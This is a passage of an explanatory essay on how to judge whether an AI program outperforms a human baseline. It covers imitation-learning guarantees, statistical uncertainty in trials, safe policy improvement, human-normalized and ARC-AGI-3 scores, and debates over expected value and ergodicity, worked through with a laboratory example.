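The even mixture's lead of 0.15 is an average over the random choice of policy at the start of a run. In any single run the program is either fast and careless or slow and careful, so it scores lower than the technician on one of the two features. If the head of the laboratory judged each run by its weaker score, the technician would get 0.5 and the program 0.4, whichever policy it drew. This reward is not a weighted sum of the features, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

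*Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (2025) sets a stricter requirement. The agent must obtain each possible total reward with the same probability as the expert, for every reward function in a finite set. This rules out gambles that the expert wouldn't have taken, but it also rules out any improvement on her results.

Ziebart, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Uniformly Superhuman Autonomy via Subdominance Minimization*, also aim to do better than the demonstrators, and compare the program's behaviour with each demonstration separately. Their features are costs, so lower is better. A behaviour Pareto dominates a demonstration if it costs no more on any feature. Its total cost is then no higher than the demonstration's under any non-negative weighting of the features, even if every demonstrator had different weights in mind. The superhuman percentile is the probability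 that the program dominates a demonstration drawn at random from the human population.

Often no behaviour dominates every demonstration, so Ziebart and colleagues minimize a loss called subdominance. For feature k, with program behaviour ξ and demonstration d, it is

max{ 0, αₖ × (fₖ(ξ) − fₖ(d)) + 1 }

where fₖ is the cost and αₖ is a positive number that the algorithm learns. The loss is zero only if the program wins by at least 1/αₖ, a safety margin that helps it beat people it hasn't seen. One version of the loss adds up the features, and another takes the largest.

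Suppose a new program scores 0.65 on both speed and care in every run, so its cost is 0.35 on each. With α = 10 for both features, the margin is 0.1.

| Technician | Speed cost | Care cost | Does the program dominate? | Subdominance (sum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.7 | No | 1.5 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.4 | Yes | 0.5 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.9 | Yes | 0 |

The program dominates three of the four technicians. It is slower than B, so B would prefer her own work if she cared only about speed. D is much worse than the program on both features and has no influence on the loss. A program that matched the average technician would have a target of 0.625 for the cost of care, compared with 0.53 if D had never worked there.

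Only B and C can influence what the program learns. If training had produced the same program without A or D, it would also have dominated them as new demonstrations. Ziebart and colleagues use this argument to prove that, on average over training sets, the superhuman percentile is at least the share of demonstrations that cannot influence the program, which is 50 per cent here. The proof requires that new demonstrators come from the same population as the old ones.

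They tested the method on recordings of 20 people, who each did 300 tasks of moving a computer cursor to a circular target. The features were the squared position, velocity and acceleration of the cursor, along the line to the target and at right angles to it. The program dominated 78 per cent of the test demonstrations. A program trained by maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a standard method based on matching average features, dominated 50 per cent. Removing the slowest demonstrations from its training data raised this to at most 72 per cent.

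People rarely move a cursor in a straight line, so the program easily beat everyone on the three sideways features. The main difficulty was getting close quickly while keeping the speed down. The researchers chose these features themselves, and the percentages don't show whether the participants would have preferred the program's movements.

*Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (Shah, Agadakos and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to stochastic policies and trains a neural network directly on the subdominance. Shah and colleagues assume that people aim for acceptable results rather than the best possible ones, and that each demonstrator may have a different standard. In a simulated moon landing, people using a game controller averaged 173 points. The main version of the program averaged 193, while programs trained by five other methods all had negative averages. This is modest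 evidence of an advantage over people, because the people's scores had a standard deviation of 118 and four other versions of the program averaged between −487 and 6.

Preserving differences between demonstrators can also be useful. *Split the Differences, Pool the Rest* (2026) studies experts who trade off several objectives differently. It criticizes methods that merge all their records, methods that learn from each expert separately, and one that uses either all of an expert's records or none of them. In the laboratory, a fast technician and a careful one may label flasks the same way, so a program could learn labelling from both but learn each one's feeding routine separately.

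### When the features leave something out

Suppose the technician neutralizes chemical waste every evening, but no feature records it. The program skips this step. The head of the laboratory gives waste disposal a weight u and divides the rest between speed and care. If the technician scores 1 on waste disposal and the program 0, the program's lead is

0.15 × (1 − u) − u

which is negative once u exceeds about 0.13. With u = 0.2, the program is 0.08 behind, although it beats the technician on everything it can measure. The max-min formula can't warn anyone, because its worst case covers only weights on the listed features.

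Matching the listed features doesn't prevent the problem either, since a program can match the technician's speed and care without disposing of waste as she does. Abbeel and Ng show that the resulting loss is at most proportional to the largest error in any state when the reward is approximated by the best weighted sum of the features. Syed and Schapire's guarantee also weakens, by twice that error on the normalized scale. These bounds are reassuring only if the designer has reason to believe that the error is small, which the demonstrations don't show because they contain no rewards.

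In some of Shah and colleagues' experiments, methods that did well on the features earned less reward than the demonstrations. On a simulated hopping robot, one of the older methods dominated demonstrations 6.4 times as often as a randomly chosen demonstration did, but averaged 601 points to the demonstrations' 858. In the moon landing with computer-generated demonstrations, a version of their own program that learned its features from people's preferences had the highest rate of domination, 2.24 times that of a random demonstration, but averaged −269 points to the demonstrations' 113. This could be because the features were incomplete, or because the programs dominated a minority of the demonstrations and did very badly otherwise. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that learned features may not support a formal guarantee.

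Copying the technician's actions would preserve the waste disposal even if nobody knew it mattered. A perfect copy has the same value as the original under every reward function, but it can't do better, and the program may need far more data to make one. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) gives an extreme example with infinitely many questions, each with several answers, all correct. A program can get the full reward without any demonstrations, but no number of them is enough to reproduce how often a particular expert gives each answer.

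A designer could instead add features until nothing is missing. Abbeel and Ng mention the extreme case of a separate feature for every combination of state and action, which can represent any reward that depends on the state and action. The feature expectations are then the discounted shares of time that a policy spends on each combination, and they add up to 1 for every policy. A program that spends more time than the technician on one combination has to spend less on another, so it can't spend more on all of them, and v* is zero. With this list, the program is guaranteed to do at least as well as the technician under every reward only if it divides its time exactly as she does.

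## Judging from a finite number of trials

If the head of the laboratory can count usable batches, she can compare the program and the technician directly. Suppose the program grows 100 batches and earns an average reward of 0.74, with a standard deviation of 0.2 from batch to batch. The technician grows 20 batches and averages 0.70, with a standard deviation of 0.25. These averages are only estimates of each policy's value.

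### The uncertainty in a lead

The standard error of an average measures how far the average typically lies from the true value. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of trials, which is 0.2/√100 = 0.02 for the program and 0.25/√20 ≈ 0.056 for the technician. If the batches are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(0.02² + 0.056²) ≈ 0.059, larger than the program's lead of 0.04. Even if the two policies were equally good, the program would lead by at least 0.04 about one time in four. A 95 per cent confidence interval for the true difference runs from about −0.08 to 0.16.

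The trial doesn't show that the two are equally good either. Suppose the head of the laboratory would accept a program that is up to 0.05 worse than the technician. The lower limit for the difference, at 95 per cent confidence, is 0.04 − 1.645 × 0.059 ≈ −0.058, so the trial doesn't show that the program meets even this weaker requirement. A trial of 100 batches would also probably not include an accident that happens once in a thousand batches.

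More batches would help, but it matters who grows them.

| Program's batches | Technician's batches | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 0.059 |
| 200 | 20 | 0.058 |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 0.056 |
| 100 | 40 | 0.044 |
| 100 | 120 | 0.030 |
| 53 | 67 | 0.041 |

Twenty more batches from the technician reduce the error more than a million more from the program, because her small sample accounts for almost 90 per cent of the variance. The last row has the same total of 120 batches as the first, but divides them in proportion to the two standard deviations, which is the most efficient split. With this split, it would take about 343 batches for the lower limit of an observed lead of 0.04 to exceed zero. If the true lead is 0.04, a trial of that size would fail to detect it half the time, and an 80 per cent chance of detecting it would take about 780 batches.

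The standard error depends on the number of people as well as the number of batches. Suppose the reference is the average technician in a large company, and the standard deviation of 0.25 combines a spread of 0.2 between technicians and 0.15 between batches grown by the same technician. If twenty technicians grow one batch each, the standard error is 0.056. If four technicians grow five batches each, it is √(0.2²/4 + 0.15²/20) ≈ 0.105, and it stays above 0.1 however many batches those four grow.

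Testing more programs makes it more likely that at least one passes by luck. If the head of the laboratory tries 20 programs that are exactly as good as the technician, and each has a 5 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. She should therefore test the winner again on new batches.

### Safe policy improvement

The laboratory could lose its cells by testing a bad program, so the head might prefer to evaluate a new program on the technician's records first. Safe policy improvement is the problem of using such records to find a new policy that is no worse than the existing one with probability at least 1 − δ. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) presents a well-known method that reweights the records according to how likely the new policy would have been to produce them.

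Suppose the technician picks a new medium at random on 20 per cent of days and averages a reward of 0.8 on those days and 0.7 on the others. A program would use the new medium on 80 per cent of days. Each record of the new medium therefore counts 0.8/0.2 = 4 times, and each record of the standard medium counts 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 times. The program's estimated reward is 0.2 × 4 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.78 a day.

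For a plan that lasts several days, the weight is the product of the daily weights. Ten consecutive days with the new medium have a weight of 4¹⁰, about a million, but the probability that the technician produces such a run is only about one in ten million. The estimate for a long plan may therefore depend on records that the laboratory doesn't have. Calculating the weights also requires the technician's probability of choosing each action, which nobody has written down. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) addresses the case where the existing policy must also be estimated.

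*Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) states a decision rule of this kind for self-driving cars. The car adopts a new policy if the lower confidence limit on the new policy's performance exceeds the current policy's estimated performance, and otherwise keeps the current one. In the laboratory trial, the program's lower limit is 0.74 − 1.645 × 0.02 ≈ 0.707, which exceeds 0.70. The program would therefore be adopted under this rule, although the trial didn't establish its lead.

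The rule gives this result because it treats the technician's 0.70 as exact. If the program were very slightly worse than the technician, a trial of this size would lead to its adoption about 29 per cent of the time, not the intended 5 per cent. The rule is more reliable when years of records give a precise estimate of the current policy's performance, but a human reference often comes from a few dozen trials.

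The laboratory head could instead compare the program's lower limit with the technician's upper limit, which is 0.70 + 1.645 × 0.056 ≈ 0.79. This is safer but stricter than necessary, because the program would need an observed lead of about 0.125, whereas a direct test of the difference requires about 0.098.

### Comparing both policies in the same environment

The gap between the two tests can be much wider when the uncertainty concerns the environment. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, estimate a model of the environment from records and put a limit on its error for each action in each state. All environments within these limits form a set. In the standard test, which they attribute to Thomas and colleagues among others, a new policy passes if

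min over ν in the set of V(new, ν) ≥ max over ν in the set of V(existing, ν)

The standard test compares the new policy's worst case with the existing policy's best case, but these may occur in different environments. In one example, part of the environment is unknown and brings either +10 or −10 under either policy, so the existing policy is worth 10 or −10. The new policy earns 1 more in a part of the environment that is known precisely, so it is worth 11 or −9. The test compares −9 with 10 and rejects the new policy, although it is better by 1 in both cases. The test would also reject the existing policy if it were compared with itself, because −10 is less than 10.

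Petrik and colleagues avoid this by subtracting before they take the minimum, as in the worst-case criterion described earlier. They choose the policy with the largest minimum lead over the existing one. The existing policy's lead over itself is 0, so the chosen policy's minimum lead is never negative. If the set contains the true environment with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen policy is at least as good as the existing one with at least that probability. The negative of the minimum lead is called robust baseline regret.

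The size of the set depends on the amount of data. With S states and A actions, if the records contain N trials of an action in a state, the error limit is

√( (2/N) × ln( S × A × 2^S / δ ) )

where the error is the sum of the absolute differences between the estimated and true probabilities of each next state. For ten states, four actions and δ = 0.05, the limit is 0.52 after 100 trials and 0.052 after 10,000. The error can never exceed 2, so the formula says nothing about an action with six trials or fewer.

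A new policy can keep the existing policy's actions in states with little data and choose different ones elsewhere, while older methods accept or reject the whole policy. Sometimes it must also choose between actions at random, as with the even mixture of fast and cautious work that was guaranteed to outperform the technician.

Petrik and colleagues prove that finding the best policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. Their practical algorithm assumes that the effects of the existing policy's actions are known exactly, since most of the records come from that policy. In a simulation of customers using a website, the algorithm did much better than the alternatives when data were scarce. Simply optimizing for the estimated model sometimes produced a policy much worse than the existing one.

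The head of the laboratory can apply the same idea without a model by pairing the trials. Suppose the program and the technician each grow a batch on the same day, with serum from the same delivery, and their results correlate at 0.8. The difference within a pair then has a standard deviation of √(0.2² + 0.25² − 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.25) = 0.15. Twenty pairs give a standard error of about 0.034, compared with 0.059 for the original 120 batches. If the lead stayed at 0.04, 39 pairs would be enough to put its lower limit above zero.

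### Human-normalized scores

Comparisons across many tasks need a common scale. Mnih and colleagues (2015), in *Human-level Control through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested an agent called DQN on 49 Atari video games and used the human-normalized score:

(agent's score − random player's score) / (human's score − random player's score)

A score of 0 matches random play and a score of 1 matches the human. "Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning" counted any score above 0.75 as comparable to human performance, and DQN reached that level on 29 games. This threshold is lower than matching the human, since an agent could pass every game while falling short by nearly a quarter of the human's advantage over random play.

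The human was a professional games tester who played about 20 episodes of each game after about two hours of practice. DQN learned each game from about 38 days' worth of play, but the score does not account for the amount of practice. Agent57 (Badia and colleagues, 2020) was the first agent to exceed the human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard collection. According to *Human-level Atari 200x Faster* (Kapturowski and colleagues, 2022), it needed nearly 80 billion frames of experience to do so. At 60 frames a second, that is about 42 years of continuous play.

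In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) objected that the tester was far from the best human players, and proposed world records as the reference. In Breakout, a random player scored 1.7 points, the tester 31.8 and DQN 401.2, which gives DQN a normalized score of 13.3. Normalized against the world record of 864 points instead, DQN scores 0.46.

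The division can also magnify errors in the human average. Suppose random actions would earn 0.60 in the laboratory trial. The program's normalized score is then 0.14/0.10 = 1.4. If the technician's true average is 0.65, one standard error lower, the score is 2.8. If her true average is 0.75, the score is 0.93, and the program is below human level.

Developers then have to combine the scores from different tasks. Suppose an agent scores 10, 0.5 and 0.5 on three tasks. The mean is 3.67, which suggests that the agent is far better than a human, although it is worse on two of the three tasks. The median is 0.5, and would still be 0.5 if the agent scored 0 on one of its weak tasks. The capped mean counts every score above 1 as 1, which gives (1 + 0.5 + 0.5)/3 ≈ 0.67. The choice of measure affects how agents rank. MuZero had a higher mean and median than Agent57 but a lower capped mean, because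 it was below the human benchmark on several games.

A capped mean reaches 1 only if the agent matches the human on every task. The cap also makes random errors one-sided. If an agent is exactly as good as the human on two tasks but by chance scores 1.1 and 0.9 in a short trial, the capped mean is 0.95.

### Counting actions in ARC-AGI-3

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark counts the actions an agent takes while learning as part of its score. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes 135 simple games, 110 of them private, played on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured squares. Players receive no instructions and have to find out what their actions do and how to win. An agent's score depends on how many actions it needs on its first attempt, compared with people who were also playing for the first time. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that internal computation does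 not count against the agent. This scoring would suit a laboratory where every mistake wastes a batch but computing time is cheap.

If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the agent needs a actions, the agent's score for that level is

min{ 1.15, (h/a)² }

and a level that it doesn't finish scores 0. *VISTA* (2026) gives this as the formula in the official scoring program. The formula printed in the *ARC-AGI-3* paper applies the cap before squaring, which would allow a score of 1.32, but the paper's text also gives the maximum as 115 per cent. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline earns 0.25, and one that takes ten times as many earns 0.01.

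Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15. The total can't exceed the combined weight of the levels the agent finished. Suppose the baseline is 10 actions on every level, and the agent finishes the first four levels in 9 actions each but never finishes the fifth. Each finished level scores 1.15, for a weighted total of 0.77, but the limit reduces this to 10/15, or 0.67.

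If the agent then finishes the fifth level in 11 actions, that level scores 0.83. The weighted total is 1.04, so the game score is capped at the maximum of 1. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* interprets a score of 100 per cent as at least matching the human baseline on every level. But under the formula, an agent can score 100 per cent even if it takes more actions than the baseline on some levels, as long as it makes up for this on other levels of the same game.

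ARC Prize introduced the 115 per cent cap in April 2026. Under the earlier cap of 100 per cent, human players who were well ahead on every level but one still scored below 100 per cent. ARC Prize also changed the baseline from the second-best player to the median player on each level, because a single lucky choice could determine the second-best result. The second-best result also tends to improve as more people play, so the old baseline depended partly on sample size.

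### The quality of the human baseline

The foundation tested about ten members of the public on each game and kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. The median for each level includes only the people who completed that level. The forum user momom2 criticizes the benchmark for this and for not analysing how the average person would score. In the published results for the 25 public games, people finished the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 per cent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48 per cent on these games. A score of 100 per cent is therefore a higher standard than matching the average tester.

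The claim that people can solve every game is also weaker than it may appear. If one person in ten can finish a game, there is a 26 per cent chance that at least two of ten testers will finish it. Since the foundation tested 414 candidate games, it may have kept some that most people couldn't finish. Only two of 14 players finished one of the public games, and only two of 12 finished another.

With so few players, the baseline for a single level is uncertain. Suppose five people finish a level in 20, 30, 40, 60 and 100 actions. The baseline is their median, 40, but the confidence interval of about 94 per cent for the true median runs from 20 to 100. An agent that takes 40 actions scores 1. If the true median were 20, it should score 0.25, and if it were 100, it should score 1.15. These errors cancel out only partly over hundreds of levels, because of the squaring and the cap.

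Participants played in person at a centre in San Francisco and had one attempt at each game. They received a fixed fee and $5 for each game they finished. ARC Prize excluded people who clicked through games without much effort. For an earlier preview, it had decided not to use results from players on its website as the baseline, because some might have played anonymously before logging in.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' knowledge of chemistry and biology, recommends that developers report the number of human participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited and the conditions in which they worked, as well as any differences between the human test and the AI test. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared reports on three leading AI models with the standard. It found that the developers included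 many of the recommended details inconsistently, and that a few were missing from all three reports.

### Why one model scored 62.7 and 99.9 per cent

When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5 per cent. In September, ARC Prize reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra, a new OpenAI model, scored 62.7 per cent on 55 private games with one harness and 99.9 per cent on the same games with another. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game and controls what the model sees at each step.

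With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses long conversations instead of dropping the oldest parts. The two headline scores come from different reasoning settings, but this explains little of the gap.

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
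|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

ARC Prize gives one score for each combination, without a margin of error, so the differences of one or two points in the last column may be due to chance.

OpenAI had found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness at that time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and condensed the record, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

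The harness changes the policy, because a model that loses part of its reasoning or its earlier observations can't use them to choose actions. A score therefore measures the model and harness together. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that news coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7 per cent.

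The Decoder reports that ARC Prize defended its official scores by saying that a standard approach without provider-specific settings allows fair comparisons between models. OpenAI argues that tests should use the settings its customers use. The Standard harness is better suited to comparing companies' models. There is a good case for using the Provider Adapter to compare models with people, since human players could remember what they had just been thinking. ARC Prize now publishes both results.

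With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and averaged 51.7 per cent fewer actions per level. The overall score hardly reflects this, because it can't exceed 100 per cent. ARC Prize concludes that Astra has surpassed the human baseline in action efficiency, but doesn't claim it has general intelligence. The games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike most of the real world.

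A harness can also contain strategies that people worked out for particular games. In tests before the release, a harness developed at Duke University raised one model's score on a variant of one game from 0 to 97.1 per cent, but left it at 0 on another game. ARC Prize published a program that scores 100 per cent on the public games by replaying human moves, so it leaves those games out of its official scores. In another test, Astra could write and run its own code, and it built maze solvers and other tools for individual games. ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools together, and notes that the human players had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad.

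## What an expected value leaves out

Each criterion so far compares two averages, the program's expected reward and the technician's. The head of the laboratory can rely on this comparison only if both averages exist, the rewards are on the same scale, she has no preference between the policies when their averages are equal, and the reward measures what she wants.

### When the mean doesn't exist

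If daily rewards lie between 0 and 1, their normalized discounted value does too, so the expected value always exists. Marklund and colleagues allow rewards of any size because their designer is unsure of the reward function and may give some weight to very large rewards. They assume that the size of the largest reward in any state has a finite average over the designer's prior. With a discount factor below 1, this assumption makes every policy's expected value finite.

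The condition can fail even if every possible reward is finite. Suppose a cell line that resists all infections would be worth 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on without end. Each possibility adds 1 to the average, so the average is infinite. The technician has a 2 per cent chance of establishing this cell line and the program a 1 per cent chance. Both have an infinite expected value, so the criterion can't distinguish them, even though the technician is twice as likely to succeed.

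The head of the laboratory could cap the value of the cell line at 2²⁰, or about a million. The line is then worth 21 on average, so the technician's chance at it is worth 0.42 and the program's is worth 0.21. But other comparisons now depend on the cap. A colleague who never attempts the line and is certain to earn 0.3 beats the program under this cap but loses to it under a cap of 2⁴⁰, which makes the program's chance worth 0.41.

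These are the payouts of the St Petersburg lottery, a puzzle about 300 years old. Daniel Bernoulli proposed averaging the logarithm of the player's wealth, which gives a finite result. But a lottery with even faster-growing prizes makes the average logarithm infinite again, and in 1934 Karl Menger concluded that only a bounded measure of value is acceptable. Peters and Gell-Mann (2014), in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, reject Menger's argument and see no good reason for the bound. They propose using the growth of wealth over time instead of its expected value.

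### One scale for every environment

A company runs two laboratories. One scores each day by the usable share of the batch, and the other by the number of usable flasks out of ten. The program beats the technicians by 0.2 of a batch in the first laboratory and trails them by 0.1 of a batch in the second. If the company converts both scores to shares and weights the laboratories equally, the program leads by 0.05. If it averages the scores as recorded, the program trails by 0.4, because the deficit in the second laboratory is measured in flasks and counts as −1.

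Units don't affect who is ahead within one laboratory, so a criterion that must hold in each laboratory separately doesn't depend on them, but an average over a prior and the expected shortfall do.

Converting flasks to shares is easy, but it doesn't settle how to compare results if the first laboratory grows skin for burn patients and the second grows yeast for a brewery. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) proves that a reward function representing someone's preferences is unique only up to a positive factor. If each laboratory has its own ranking of outcomes, each reward function can be rescaled separately, so the rankings don't determine how much reward in one laboratory equals a given reward in the other.

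A single person who ranks the outcomes of both laboratories can supply the rate. The company could ask her what risk of losing 0.2 of a batch of skin would be as bad as certainly losing 0.1 of a batch of yeast. If she answers 10 per cent, the loss of yeast is equivalent to losing 0.02 of a batch of skin, and the program's average lead is (0.2 − 0.02)/2 = 0.09 of a batch of skin. Human-normalized scores don't need such a judgment, because by convention they count the human's lead over random play as 1 in every game.

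Adding a constant to every reward can also change which agent scores higher when tasks vary in length. A program that finishes a job in two days with a reward of −0.2 a day scores −0.4, and a technician who takes five days at −0.1 a day scores −0.5. If someone adds 1 to each daily reward to make the numbers positive, the program scores 1.6 and the technician 4.5.

### When equal averages are equally good

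Bowling and colleagues examine the reward hypothesis, the claim that all goals amount to maximizing the expected sum of a numerical reward. They describe a goal as a ranking of lotteries, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible history. They prove that a reward function can represent the ranking if and only if the ranking satisfies five axioms.

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
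- Transitivity: someone who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, ranks A at least as high as C.
- Independence: someone who prefers A to B also prefers a coin toss between A and C to the same coin toss between B and C.
- Continuity: if A ranks above B and B above C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: adding the same step at the start of two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor γ between 0 and 1, which may depend on the step.

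The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They guarantee a utility function u, a number for each history, whose expected value reproduces the ranking. The fifth makes it possible to build u from rewards for single steps:

u(step, then h) = r(step) + γ(step) × u(h)

Two policies with the same expected utility are then equally good, however different their risks.

A common kind of safety rule violates independence. Suppose the head of the laboratory wants the highest yield among plans with at most a 1 per cent risk of contamination. Plan A yields 0.7 without risk, and plan B yields 0.8 with a risk of 1.5 per cent, so she chooses A. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the technician does the work, with a yield of 0.7 and no risk, or the program carries out her chosen plan. With plan B, the overall risk is 0.75 per cent, which the rule allows, and the average yield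 is 0.75, compared with 0.70 for plan A, so she now chooses B. No reward function can represent this rule for all such choices, because it would have to weigh contamination against yield at a fixed rate, which the rule doesn't do.

People's choices also conflict with independence. In an example by the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer $1 million for certain to a lottery with a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. The second choice differs from the first only in replacing an 89 per cent chance of $1 million with nothing in both options, so independence requires anyone who prefers the certain $1 million to prefer the 11 per cent chance of $1 million as well. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan,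 2024) cites this paradox as a reason why the axiom excludes risk-sensitive goals.

Abel and colleagues also question completeness, the assumption that any two outcomes can be compared. Someone may be unable to compare happiness with justice, or a walk on the beach with a breakfast, which is different from finding them equally good. A reward function cannot represent this, because any two numbers can be compared. Abel and colleagues recommend that designers learn what they give up by using a reward, and consider other ways of describing goals.

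Failures of the fifth axiom are easier to fix. If the head wants consecutive batches to come from different cell lines, the worth of today's batch depends on yesterday's, so a reward based only on the latest step can't express her goal. Including yesterday's cell line in the latest observation solves this. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) presents efficient algorithms that decide whether a reward of this kind can express a given task, and construct one if it can.

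The axioms permit some caution. The head could value a year's output by its square root, so each additional batch matters less than the one before. Her preferences would satisfy the first four axioms, but she would not be indifferent between two policies with the same average number of batches. Expected reward and expected output agree only if the reward is proportional to output.

### Short horizons and risk

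Sometimes an expected value seems reckless only because it covers too short a period. Suppose a human earns 0.95 on every trial, while an agent earns 1 with probability 0.99 and otherwise 0. On a single trial, the agent leads by 0.99 to 0.95. But suppose a zero also ends everything, so that neither the agent nor anyone else can earn more. The agent then survives 100 trials with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. Its expected total is

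0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63

compared with 95 for the human.

The expected total over the whole run therefore favours the human, even without risk aversion. The agent has the higher expected total in runs of up to nine trials, and the human has the higher total in longer runs. In an endless run with discounting, the agent's normalized value is 0.99(1 − γ)/(1 − 0.99γ), which is 0.908 at γ = 0.9 and 0.952 at γ = 0.8. The human's value is 0.95 in both cases, so a designer who sets γ below about 0.81 will still prefer the agent.

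*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example. A delivery robot can take a safe route, which earns 80 points, or a direct route, which earns 90 but carries a 1 per cent risk that someone in a crowd destroys the robot. The direct route averages about 89 points on one trip, but the safe route has a higher expected total over 23 or more trips.

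A longer horizon doesn't help with a choice that occurs only once. Suppose the laboratory has one irreplaceable tissue sample. The technician would save half the cells for certain. The program would save all of them with probability 0.52 and none otherwise. The expected shares are 0.50 and 0.52, and nothing that happens later depends on the result. Someone who maximizes the expected share chooses the program, and someone who maximizes the expected square root of the share chooses the technician, by about 0.71 to 0.52. Both satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and differ only in their attitude to risk.

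The choice would be easier for an organization with 10,000 such samples, if the outcomes were independent and only the total mattered. The program would save about 5,200 samples, with a standard deviation of about 50, so it would almost certainly save more than the technicians, who would save the equivalent of 5,000.

### The dispute over ergodicity

With some gambles, the expected total is misleading however far ahead we look. Suppose the program multiplies the laboratory's stock of cells by either 1.5 or 0.6 each week, with equal probability, while the technician keeps the stock constant. The average factor is 1.05, so after 100 weeks the program's expected stock is 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 131 times the original, because a few enormous successes raise the average. A typical run, with 50 good weeks and 50 bad ones, ends with only (1.5 × 0.6)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005 of the original. The program finishes ahead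 of the technician only if it has at least 56 good weeks, and the probability of that is about 14 per cent.

Peters and Gell-Mann use the same odds for a gamble with money. They call a quantity ergodic if its expected value stays constant over time and its average over one long run approaches that expected value. Wealth is not ergodic in this gamble, so its expected value doesn't describe what happens to one person over time. They therefore look for a related quantity that is ergodic and maximize its expected value. This is the change in wealth when a gamble adds or subtracts amounts that don't depend on wealth, and the change in the logarithm of wealth when a gamble multiplies wealth. In the laboratory, the logarithm of the stock changes by an average of (ln 1.5 + ln 0.6)/2 ≈ −0.053 a week, so the stock typically shrinks by about 5 per cent a week.

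If the program can choose how much of the stock to risk each week, risking everything still gives the highest expected stock, but risking a quarter gives the highest long-term growth. Each week then multiplies the stock by 1.125 or 0.9, and a typical 100-week run ends with 1.0125⁵⁰ ≈ 1.9 times the original stock. Baumann and colleagues report that a standard learning algorithm, trained on the money version, learned to risk less than everything but still lost money in the long run. *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (2023) presents a method that learns a suitable transformation from the data, so that maximizing an expected value also maximizes long-term growth.

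Baumann and colleagues use the delivery robot to introduce non-ergodic rewards, but the problem in this example is really the short horizon. Every robot on the direct route is eventually destroyed, so the average over many robots and the average over one robot's life both go to zero. These rewards meet the paper's condition for long-run ergodicity and fail only a stricter one, which requires the two averages to agree from the first step. The two averages differ in the long run when a trap catches only some runs. If a program falls into a trap on the first day with probability 0.3, and otherwise earns 1 a day forever, the average over all runs is 0.7, but each run averages either 0 or 1.

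In a 2019 article in *Nature Physics*, Ole Peters accused economics of assuming ergodicity indiscriminately. In *Economists’ views on the ergodicity problem* (2020), Doctor, Wakker and Wang reply that expected utility theory makes no such assumption. It ranks probability distributions, including those for a choice someone makes only once, without requiring anyone to experience the average. They argue that only Peters's own theory needs ergodicity.

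Doctor and colleagues also construct a case in which maximizing growth gives an absurd result. Someone with $10,000 faces three rounds. Under process A, every round divides the person's wealth by 1,000, leaving far less than a cent at the end. Under process B, each round multiplies it by 10 with probability 0.9999, and otherwise divides it by 10 to the power of 200,000. B leaves the person with $10 million more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But the average change in the base-10 logarithm of wealth is −3 a round for A and about −19 for B, so A has the higher growth rate. They add that people care about what they can consume along the way as well as their final wealth.

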